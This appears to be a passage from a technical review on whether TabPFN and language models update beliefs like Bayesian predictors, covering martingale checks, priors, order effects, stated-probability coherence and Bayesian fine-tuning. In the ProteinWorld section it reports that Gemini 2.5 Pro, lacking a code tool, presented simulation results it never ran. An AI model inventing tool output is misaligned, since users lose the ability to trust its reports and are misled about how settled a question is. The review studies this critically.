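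Shi and colleagues examined the predicted mean. They gave TabPFN 20 different samples of 100 protein mutations and asked how one particular mutation would change a protein's stability. Six samples led to a positive estimate and 14 to a negative one. The error in such estimates comes partly from variation between samples and partly from bias, the gap that would remain after averaging over all samples of that size. With small samples, intervals based only on variation between perturbed copies of the data contained the reference value 61% to 84% of the time, against a target of 95%. Widening each interval by the largest shift seen in any perturbed copy raised this to between 97% and 100%. More data can reduce the bias, but the bias can't be seen in the spread of the estimates. This also explains why Nagler and Rügamer needed such a wide spread.

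### What more examples in the context cannot change

The examples in the context give the network information about the current task but don't update its weights, and a different network trained on the same prior might make different predictions from the same examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) measures this uncertainty about the weights in a small transformer. Each task is a rule $z = ax + by$ in arithmetic modulo $p$, where numbers wrap around after $p-1$, and the network has to infer the hidden $a$ and $b$ from examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$. The paper approximates a posterior over the weights in two ways and compares the predictions of networks drawn from it.

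As the context grew from 1 to 32 examples, accuracy rose, and the average entropy of the individual networks fell and then levelled off. Disagreement between the networks first rose and then fell. Qchohi and Rossi call the average entropy aleatoric, but here more examples could remove most of it. If $p$ is 29 and all rules are equally likely, 29 rules usually remain after one example, and an ideal learner's prediction for a new pair has an entropy of $\log 29 = 3.37$ nats. A second example normally identifies the rule and removes all of this entropy. Well-trained networks would agree with each other throughout, so a decomposition based on weights would count none of the 3.37 nats as epistemic.

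Disagreement may rise at first because some networks infer the rule from fewer examples than others. After one example, all the networks can give similarly uncertain predictions, and after many, they can all predict the same answer. The posterior over weights was the same at every context length, so the later fall in disagreement came from a change in how that posterior affected the predictions, not from the context providing evidence about which weights are right.

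More training tasks did reduce the uncertainty about the weights. With 32 tasks, disagreement made up most of the total uncertainty. With 256 or more, it dropped sharply as the network became better at handling rules it had not seen in training. A TabPFN user cannot reduce the uncertainty this way, because collecting more rows for a table adds nothing to the pretraining.

A wrong prior is a separate problem, which more context can fix unless the prior rules out the truth. Suppose an ideal network was trained on coins, 99% with a bias of 0.6 and 1% fair. Given a fair coin, it strongly favours 0.6 at first. Each flip adds an average of 0.020 nats of evidence that the coin is fair, so the odds are even after about 225 flips. If the training data had included no fair coins, the network would be misspecified and would keep predicting 0.6 after any number of flips.

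## Language models predicting coin flips and simulated patients

TabPFN can predict from a dataset because it was trained on datasets. A general language model is trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet it often picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this is Bayesian inference too, with the model inferring the unknown task from the examples as one would infer a coin's unknown bias from its flips.

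One of their examples is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts biographies well has to infer from the opening words what kind of text it has in front of it. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a text its concept. The prediction after a prompt is then an average over concepts $c$:

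$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

More examples shift the posterior weight towards the concept they share.

Prompts, though, can jump between examples in ways that ordinary text does not, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps can count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the top-ranked output still converges to the right one if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than a jump can provide against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept by 0.5 nats on average and a jump can reduce this by at most 0.2. Twenty examples then favour it by at least 6 nats on average, or odds of about 400 to 1. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that text. It covers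 only which output ranks first, so the probabilities could still be wrong and uncertainty might not fall by the right amount.

To test the theory, they trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the networks failed on concepts missing from the training text. Reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%. A low loss didn't guarantee good in-context learning. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, had almost the same loss on held-out text (1.33 and 1.35), but the transformer answered 81% of the prompts correctly and the LSTM 96%.

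Large models can do tasks that were not in their training data. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, 2023) asked models to identify which of two people had written private messages that could not have been in any training set. Nearly all the models did better than chance. On standard classification tasks, the entropy of the predictions fell as the prompt grew and rose when they replaced the labels with random ones. Both changes are in the direction that Bayesian updating would suggest. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this Bayesian theory from toy problems to large models.

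### Letting a model continue the data

Falck and colleagues tested the Bayesian account on problems with known answers. They motivate the test with a drug trial that plans for 100 patients and has results for 50. The company has a language model simulate the remaining 50 many times and uses the results to decide whether to stop early. This is forward sampling, which makes sense only if the simulated patients add no new information.

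The experiments used three kinds of artificial data: coin flips, numbers and patient records. The coins had a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The numbers came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. Half the patients had a fever, and the probability of disease was 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without. The prompt stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. After 20, 50 or 100 flips or numbers, the model generated further ones, either half or twice as many as it had been given. It produced 200 continuations in each setting. For the patient records, it produced 80 continuations, each half as long as the observed record. The main text gives the length of the observed record as 80 patients, but the appendix gives it as 100.

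A language model assigns probabilities to whole sequences, so it automatically satisfies one part of coherence. Its probability of heads on flip 60, averaged over its own simulations of flips 51 to 59, equals its current probability of heads on flip 60. The martingale property also requires flip 60 to have the same probability of heads as flip 51. A Bayesian who thought the coin was wearing out would also violate this requirement, but the prompt ruled out wear.

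Write $z_i^{(j)}$ for item $i$ of continuation $j$, with $J$ continuations of $m$ items each. The first statistic measures drift, by comparing the two halves of each continuation:

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big(z_i^{(j)} - z_{i+m/2}^{(j)}\big).$$

If heads make up 60% of the first halves and 66% of the second halves, $T_1$ is −0.06. For the normal data, Falck and colleagues also computed $T_1$ with squared values, which reveals a drift in the variance.

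A model can avoid drift and still get the dependence between flips wrong. The second statistic therefore checks whether an outcome is related to its immediate successor in the same way as to an outcome $k$ steps later:

$$T_{2,k} = \frac1J\sum_{j}\,\frac1m\sum_{i} z_i^{(j)}\,\big(z_{i+1}^{(j)} - z_{i+k}^{(j)}\big),$$

where $i$ runs from 1 to $m-k-1$.

The coin that repeats its previous result 90% of the time lands heads half the time throughout, so $T_1$ is zero. But two neighbouring flips are both heads 45% of the time, against about 25% for two flips far apart, and $T_{2,k}$ approaches 0.2. The tolerance has to be tight because the reducible variance is the probability of two heads minus the squared probability of one. After 25 heads in 50 flips, that variance is only 0.0047, so an error of 0.005 in the probability of two heads can double it or reduce it to zero.

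The last statistic, $T_3$, measures spread. Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and took the interquartile range of the estimates, the width of their middle half. This range should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of observed flips $n$ grows. For all three statistics, they ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model to see what values to expect.

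### Which models passed

On short continuations of the coin data, most models stayed within the range of the Bayesian reference. The main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside that range for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were much more common when the continuations were twice as long as the observed data. Only Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were tested with 1,000 simulated flips after 100 real ones, and both drifted steadily towards more ones, although nothing in the data supported that.

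Falck and colleagues expected some trouble with long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations and discarded outliers before computing the drift and dependence statistics.

The models did worse on the normal data, even over short distances. They often passed over short distances when the mean was 0, but with a mean of −1 and 100 observed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's simulated numbers, however, had a variance of only 0.711. The variance stated in the prompt was 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that, so no Bayesian model with the stated distribution could have produced such numbers. Normal data are harder partly because a number such as −1.3 takes several tokens, the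 units of text that a model predicts one by one, whereas a coin flip takes one. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records, where each diagnosis was a yes or no.

Falck and colleagues measured the spread only for a fair coin with short continuations, where the models had roughly passed the other checks. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer but didn't quite match it. GPT-3.5's spread was too narrow after few flips and too wide after many. A strong prior centred on the true bias would explain the narrow spread but not the wide one, because it would keep the spread below the Bayesian reference however many flips the model saw. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) found a related slowdown in stylised problems. In-context learning was at first as efficient as a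 Bayes-optimal estimator, but fell behind as the context grew.

How a model is trained seems to matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only tested models with instruction tuning, extra training that makes a model follow requests, and they did worse on the coins than the largest GPT-3 model. When Falck and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of flips from coins of random bias, much as one trains a prior-data fitted network, it came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some checks. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that Bayesian prediction depends on the training environment, and finds no consistent evidence of it in language models in practice. The tested models date from 2020 to 2024. Current models are far stronger and often reason before they answer, so the failures may not carry over.

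### Rules that would pass the checks

Passing the checks would have shown less than it might seem. The table shows the results of applying them to three simple rules for predicting coin flips. Each rule starts from a record with equal numbers of heads and tails, and the simulated continuations are half as long as the record. The spread is the standard deviation of the simulated frequency of heads.

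| Rule | $T_1$ and $T_2$ | Spread after 50 flips | Spread after 200 flips | Reducible variance after 50 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian, uniform prior | pass | 0.121 | 0.061 | 0.0047 |
| Observed frequency, not updated on simulated flips | pass | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.9 times the old prediction, plus 0.1 after heads | pass | 0.223 | 0.292 | 0.25 |

The martingale property holds exactly for all three rules, so neither $T_1$ nor $T_2$ distinguishes them. The frozen rule, which keeps to the observed frequency, is the bootstrap again and has no reducible uncertainty. Its spread nevertheless halves when the data quadruple, as it should. Most of the spread in a short continuation is noise from the 25 flips, which accounts for about two thirds of the variance even under the exact rule. The frozen rule can be identified by its spread, which is 17% too low, but detecting that difference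 takes many continuations.

The recency rule starts here from a prediction of one half. Its spread grows with the amount of data, so $T_3$ detects it immediately. This makes the spread the most informative of the three statistics for studying expected uncertainty reduction, provided its level is considered as well as its rate of decline. Even a perfect match would apply only to simulated data, so it could not reveal a misspecified model.

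### Poor priors

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models update roughly as a Bayesian would, and that most of their error comes from badly calibrated priors. They gave open models 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded the probabilities of the two outcomes. Every model leaned towards heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped models without instruction tuning, which mostly stayed at 60 to 80% heads whatever the stated bias. Including example flips helped much more. Three examples greatly improved the predictions, though some error remained after 100. Model size made little difference.

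An ill-suited prior is a good explanation for wrong predictions after few flips, but it can't explain drift, because the martingale property holds for every fixed prior. A Bayesian who starts out convinced that coins favour heads will simulate too many heads, but on average equally many in each half of a continuation. Falck and colleagues also report that replacing their uniform prior with $\mathrm{Beta}(1,11)$, which strongly favours tails, moved the reference ranges for one set of coin tests by only about 0.0001.

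A prior should also lose influence as data accumulates. If it counts as much as two imaginary flips and favours heads at 70%, it shifts the estimate for a coin with a bias of 0.2 by just 0.01 after 100 flips. Kossen and colleagues found that language models' preferences from pretraining were much harder to overcome. They swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews counted as negative and vice versa. The models learned the swapped labels to some extent, but their predictions levelled off at a higher entropy than with the normal labels. For the largest Llama 2 model, the entropy gap at the maximum prompt length was 0.17 on review sentiment and 1.00 on news topics. An instruction explaining the swap helped only at first. For a Bayesian, seven examples that each provided one nat of evidence would cancel prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against swapped labels. The models' preferences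 persisted, at least within the prompt lengths they could accept.

Gupta and colleagues' own second experiment suggests that forgetting is another source of error. They showed the models 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.75, followed by 50 with a bias of 0.25, and compared the predictions with a Beta distribution whose parameters fade:

$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + [\text{heads}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + [\text{tails}].$$

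Each bracket is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral. Since the total weight of the evidence can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, these models had an effective memory of about 1.4 to 11 flips. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, which seems too mild for most of these values.

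At $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula becomes the table's recency rule once the record is long, so its predictions for a fair coin never settle. The models may not discount old flips this quickly with every coin, because the bias in the experiment changed, and a Bayesian who allowed for changes would discount old flips too. Gupta and colleagues measured only the probability of the next flip. Even when that probability is plausible, it does not determine how much uncertainty later flips would remove.

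### The order of the examples

An exact Bayesian who considers the examples exchangeable ignores their order. To test whether language models do too, Kossen and colleagues built prompts with equally many normal and swapped labels. They put the normal labels first in one version, put the swapped labels first in another, and alternated the two in a third. For almost all tasks and models, the order changed the predictions, which leaned towards whichever labeling was closer to the question. These models therefore did not treat the examples as exchangeable, although, as with the changing coin, favoring later examples is sensible if the rule may have changed along the way.

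Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this result and ask how much it costs. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when it reads the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_g$ over orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0.$$

The left side is the extra log loss from using a single random order, and $J$ is the part of it that averaging removes. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.7 with one order and 0.5 with the other. The average is 0.6, so averaging removes the entire extra loss of 0.021 nats.

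They measured these quantities on Qwen2.5, a family of open models. After 256 flips, the 7-billion-parameter model had an extra loss of 0.020 bits with a single order. A companion test, which averaged over orders and measured the divergence in the opposite direction, gave 0.0022 bits. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the order. When the model answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over the order of the passages reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token. On a standard multiple-choice exam, averaging reduced it by only 0.002 nats per question and did not reliably raise accuracy.

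They traced the effect to the position encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands in the text. Small transformers they trained without one were unaffected by order. In Qwen, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variance between orders by a factor of 21, but it also raised the log loss by 0.020 nats, presumably because the model had never been trained on such input.

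The formula holds for any predictor, Bayesian or not, and averaging helps for the same reason that it helps an ensemble of networks, so the evidence for Bayesian behavior comes from the measurements. These are reassuring for someone who only needs the next prediction, but less so for someone who wants to know how far the uncertainty will fall. After 256 flips, the mutual information between the next flip and the bias is only about 0.0028 bits. The extra loss with a single order is seven times as large, and even the averaged prediction has an error nearly as large as the mutual information. The probabilities predicted from a single order were off by 0.04 on average, whereas the posterior standard deviation of the bias is at most 0.031.

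Averaging over orders does not restore the martingale property either. The cautious forecaster with the $\mathrm{Beta}(n/2,n/2)$ prior ignores order, yet its predictions still drift towards one half in its own simulations. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed flips before each continuation in their martingale checks, so their results were already averages over the order of the real data. They did not shuffle the simulated flips, and it is unclear whether doing so would have helped. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) averages its uncertainty estimates over permuted prompts, which avoids retraining the model but takes more computation for every prediction.

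### Asking the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test from random numbers, an unusual request for a language model, to multiple-choice questions, which let them read the model's exact probability for every option. They instructed two small open models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, to answer the same question many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt before the next. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

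They reduced this early drift in two ways. The first was to draw up to five independent answers in the normal way and place them in the prompt as a start. The second was to fine-tune the model with a loss that pulls its early predictions towards the average of its later ones. Both methods worked, and combining them worked best. Kim and colleagues prove that the model is approximately a martingale if its earlier and later predictions are close enough over all the relevant distances.

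Predictions that settle are not necessarily accurate. On a test of common-sense knowledge, Llama's drift was transient but made its answers less accurate. Llama answered 78% of the questions correctly when asked once, but without independent answers at the start, the frequencies from its repeated answers were right on only 50%. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for a martingale but do not prove that there is one.

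Calibration had no simple relationship to coherence. The table shows the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy, so lower values mean better calibration.

| Method | TinyMMLU (exam questions) | AI2-ARC (science questions) | CSQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five independent ones | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
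| Fine-tuned, one independent answer | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five independent answers | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Fine-tuning with five independent answers beat the single question on all three tests. Without fine-tuning, the five independent answers reduced the drift on the common-sense questions but made calibration clearly worse.

The setting also changes what reducible uncertainty means. A model's tenth answer to a question adds no information about the world, so forward sampling can show only how the model responds to its own earlier answers. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. Its repeated answers might settle at 60% A in every run, in which case none of the uncertainty would count as reducible. They might also settle on A alone in 60% of the runs and on B alone in the rest, in which case all of it would. Both patterns satisfy the martingale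 property. The fine-tuning loss doesn't distinguish between them, since even a model that ignored its earlier answers would already have matching early and late predictions. In either case, looking up the correct answer would remove all 0.673 nats of entropy.

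## Language models that state their beliefs, reason and run code

Given a prior, some evidence and a list of hypotheses, a language model can also write out a posterior as text, for example 0.8 for a biased coin and 0.2 for a fair one. It still produces these digits by predicting tokens, but it can first write thousands of tokens of reasoning, which may apply Bayes' rule line by line or include a program that does. The coin tests instead took the uncertainty directly from the model's predictions for the next flip. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models defer to their users, defines a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it gives when asked, without assuming that they match anything inside the model. This section uses the word in the same sense.

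### Coherence within and across conversations

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, by Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal, uses bets to test whether the numbers a model states are probabilities at all, which is worth checking before comparing a stated posterior with the correct one. If a model gives an event probability $q$, then $q$ should be a fair price for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and 55% that someone else would. A bookmaker who sold it both contracts at those prices would collect 1.05 and pay out 1 whoever won. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the axioms of probability.

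The tests covered three rules and three models, with ten scenarios per rule. Under the rules, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, a narrower event can't be more probable than a wider one, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book when each question had its own chat. When the questions shared a chat, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model.

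The high rate across chats is less serious than it sounds, because even small deviations count and the models' answers vary at random. If each answer is equally likely to be right, 5 points too high or 5 points too low, the probabilities given for an event and its opposite add up to 1 only a third of the time. But some deviations were large. Gemini gave 35% for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan by a certain date and 88% for no blockade, which implies 12% for a blockade. The first answer has an entropy of 0.647 nats and the second 0.367, so the uncertainty appears to fall by 0.28 nats without any new evidence. A reduction measured by comparing answers from different chats may therefore come from differences in the wording of the questions.

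Coherence within a chat is easier, since the model can subtract its earlier answer from 1. But this coherence doesn't show that the first answer summarized the model's information well. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models making medical diagnoses had information relevant to their decisions that their stated probabilities left out.

### Animals and invented proteins

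Filbry and colleagues then tested belief updating in two games. In 20 Questions, the model can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. They ran one game for each of 40 animals. The model keeps a list of candidates and rates how well each fits all the answers so far. These ratings, rescaled to sum to one, are its posterior. The reference posterior comes from the same model's answers about one animal and one question at a time.

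For example, suppose the answers to "Does it swim?" and "Does it lay eggs?" are both yes. Asked about each question separately, the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.9 and 1 for a penguin, and 0.3 and 1 for an albatross. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the penguin a probability of 0.75. If the model rates the overall fit at 0.9 for the penguin and 0.6 for the albatross, its own posterior for the penguin is 0.6. The test measures whether the model's overall judgement agrees with its judgements about each answer, and it would not detect that the model was wrong about albatrosses.

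The second game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each of its five artificial worlds has six possible experiments and eight classes of protein, with invented names so that the model can't rely on memory. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each protein's hidden attributes, and how each experiment's result depends on them. Each class was the correct answer once in each world, giving 40 runs of six experiments each. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one normally distributed attribute exactly, so the posterior has a short formula. In the hard version, attributes depend on each other nonlinearly and experiments combine several of them, so computing the posterior requires an integral with no closed form.

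The error measure is $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{Bayes}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})$, which heavily penalises ruling out a hypothesis too soon. Filbry and colleagues replaced stated probabilities of zero with one in a million, so wrongly excluding a protein whose Bayesian probability is 0.261 adds about 3.3 nats.

Without reasoning, none of the five tested models updated accurately in either game. In a small example with four proteins and a uniform prior, the correct posterior after one measurement is 0.967 for the first protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its entropy fell by only 0.73 nats instead of the correct 1.24. Weaker models did no better than chance. By the end of the games, every model put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

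### Reasoning and code

Three of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer. In this mode, Gemma 4 31B calculated the density of the measurement under each protein, multiplied by the prior, rescaled, and got probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Across the simple worlds, the three models' divergence from the exact posterior was close to zero after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B was as successful as the Bayesian agent. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short when the model ran out of tokens. The models also kept checking correct results for thousands of tokens. The improvement was smaller in 20 Questions, although Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In that game, a framework that keeps the posterior outside the model no longer gave a consistent advantage.

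Reasoning was not enough for the hard worlds. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors after two experiments in another small example with four proteins and a uniform prior. The last column shows how far entropy fell from the prior's 1.386 nats.

| Method | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 0.839 |
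| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.697 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | 0.053 |
| Reference | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0.042 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly identified the integral as intractable and proposed estimating it by simulation. It could not run a simulation, but reported results as if it had. When told not to simulate, it replaced the attributes with their averages and ruled out two proteins that should together have received 42% of the probability. When it could run Python, it wrote a program that drew a million sets of attributes for each protein and averaged the probability of the observed results. This brought the posterior close to the reference, and the divergence was near zero across the hard worlds.

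The two experiments provided almost no information, justifying a fall in uncertainty of only 0.042 nats. Without code, Gemini's stated uncertainty fell about 20 times as far, so someone who saw only the final probabilities would have concluded that the experiments had nearly settled the question. Not every model invents simulation output. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it had no code tool and went straight to a rough approximation.

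### What the calculation updates

The model's weights stay fixed in all these tests. In ProteinWorld, each prompt contains the original prior and every result so far, and the model works out the posterior from these instead of updating its previous posterior. Filbry and colleagues warn that later evidence can't revive a hypothesis with zero probability, which is true if each posterior becomes the next prior. Here, a protein excluded by mistake after two experiments can return after the third, because the model starts again from the original prior.

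If the calculation is correct, the stated posterior has the guarantees of exact conditioning, whichever model or program evaluates the formula. These guarantees don't cover 20 Questions, where new animals join the list during the game, because strict Bayesian inference requires every animal to be on the list from the start. If the list grows from three equally likely animals to six, the entropy rises from 1.099 to 1.792 nats.

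One can check the martingale property without knowing the likelihood, because it makes the expected squared change in belief equal the expected fall in variance, as it did for the coin. If a probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5, the squared changes add up to $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$, but the variance ends where it started. This can occasionally happen to a Bayesian, but the excess of squared change over the fall in variance should average zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the check to models that choose experiments, and uses another language model to extract the stated beliefs from their reasoning. It concludes that the first batch of data overwrote most of the prior and that later updates were better calibrated. The average is again over data that the model itself expects, so excess movement can also come from a bad prior.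 For example, a well-founded drop from 0.9 to 0 has a squared change of 0.81, but the variance falls by only 0.09.

Other studies measure the correlation between stated updates and Bayesian ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found higher correlations in larger models. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs extracted from a model's internal activity were at first closer to Bayesian updating than its stated beliefs, and that updating deteriorated over long games. But correlation is a poor measure of how much uncertainty falls, because a model that always moved the log odds half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. Starting from even odds, it would reach a probability of 0.75 when Bayesian updating would give 0.9.

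*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantity and sometimes matched the Bayesian posterior, but these gains did not reliably improve their predictions of outcomes. For such a model, the entropy over hypotheses may fall without reducing predictive uncertainty.

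### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

One can also train a model to update its beliefs better, rather than give it time or tools. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and then learns which one the user chose. The simulated user has one of 624 possible combinations of fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and cost. An exact Bayesian assistant starts by treating all combinations as equally likely and, after each round, rules out those that don't fit the user's choice.

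They trained three small models in two ways, on the flights that users chose or on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong. The table gives the models' accuracy on new sets of flights after the first and fifth rounds. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
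| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58%, 81% | | |

The original models learned almost nothing after the first round, and prompting them to reason did not help much. Training improved them greatly, and part of the improvement carried over to choosing hotels and shopping for real products. On the shopping task, Gemma's accuracy after the last round was 54% before this training, 61% after training on correct answers and 73% after training on the Bayesian model's recommendations.

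Surprisingly, training on the Bayesian's guesses works better than training on the correct answers, even when the guesses are wrong. Training on correct answers under log loss also leads to Bayesian predictions if there is enough data, which is how TabPFN learns. But Qiu and colleagues had only ten conversations per user, and in the early rounds the user's choice depends heavily on preferences that the model has had no chance to learn. The Bayesian's guess depends only on evidence available to the model, so it is probably a less noisy target. However, a model that imitated the best guesses perfectly would put all its probability on the recommended flight, and its output would no longer show how uncertain the Bayesian had been.

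Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for that uncertainty inside the trained Gemma models. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The entropy of its choices also followed the assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30. It gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with the assistant's 0.46. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is too decisive. But the assistant's 0.46 depends on a setting for how strictly it favours the best flight, and is not its chance of being right, which was 81% by the fifth round.

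They then trained a linear readout to recover beliefs about the user's preferences from each network's internal activity, and fed these beliefs into the exact decision rule. Agreement rose from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the other. So the Bayesian-trained model was already using nearly all the information the readout could recover, and most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs. When they overwrote its internal belief about one preference, its recommendation correctly changed or stayed the same 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model.

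They also blocked some connections between parts of the conversation. Agreement fell to 68% when the model could only combine all the rounds at once, and to 56% when it could only pass information from one round to the next. This suggests that the network, as with the ProteinWorld prompts, works more from the whole record than from a running posterior. The evidence is weak because both restrictions reduced agreement.

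*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to write down its posterior beliefs. In a film recommendation task, the model learns from a Bayesian teacher to write its average estimate of each of eight preference weights and a score for every film, then recommends the highest-scoring one. A reader can see whether a bad recommendation came from the weights or the scoring, but not how uncertain the weights are, because the model writes only averages. In another task, the model works out a hidden logic circuit and writes a probability for each bit of the circuit's truth table. These probabilities don't determine the total uncertainty either. For example, if two bits must match and are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1, each has a probability of one half, but treating them as independent gives an entropy of 1.386 nats instead of 0.693.

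### Errors that a correct calculation preserves

ProteinWorld supplies the prior and the likelihood, and 20 Questions accepts whatever likelihoods the model states. Outside such games, the model has to provide the prior and the likelihood itself, and applying Bayes' rule doesn't test whether they are any good.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated posteriors with the ones implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods. They call the divergence between the two the information processing gap. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to produce a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified.

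A model might assign an illness a prior probability of 0.1, and a symptom a probability of 0.8 with the illness and 0.2 without it. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.31 that a patient with the symptom has the illness, but the model gives 0.6. If 27% of patients have the illness before the symptom is known, 0.6 is correct and the prior was wrong. Replacing 0.6 with 0.31 for consistency would then make the answer worse. A gap of zero between the model's answer and the result of Bayes' rule shows only that the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

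A bad prior loses influence as data accumulate. *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression* reports that three models mostly got the direction of effects right on data about heart disease and concrete, but that their moderately informative priors were often too confident. Suppose a model suggests an effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true effect is 0 and the data give an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.2. Exact updating gives a posterior mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.09, a narrow distribution far from the true effect. If a hundred times as much data also gave an estimate of 0, the posterior mean would be 0.04.

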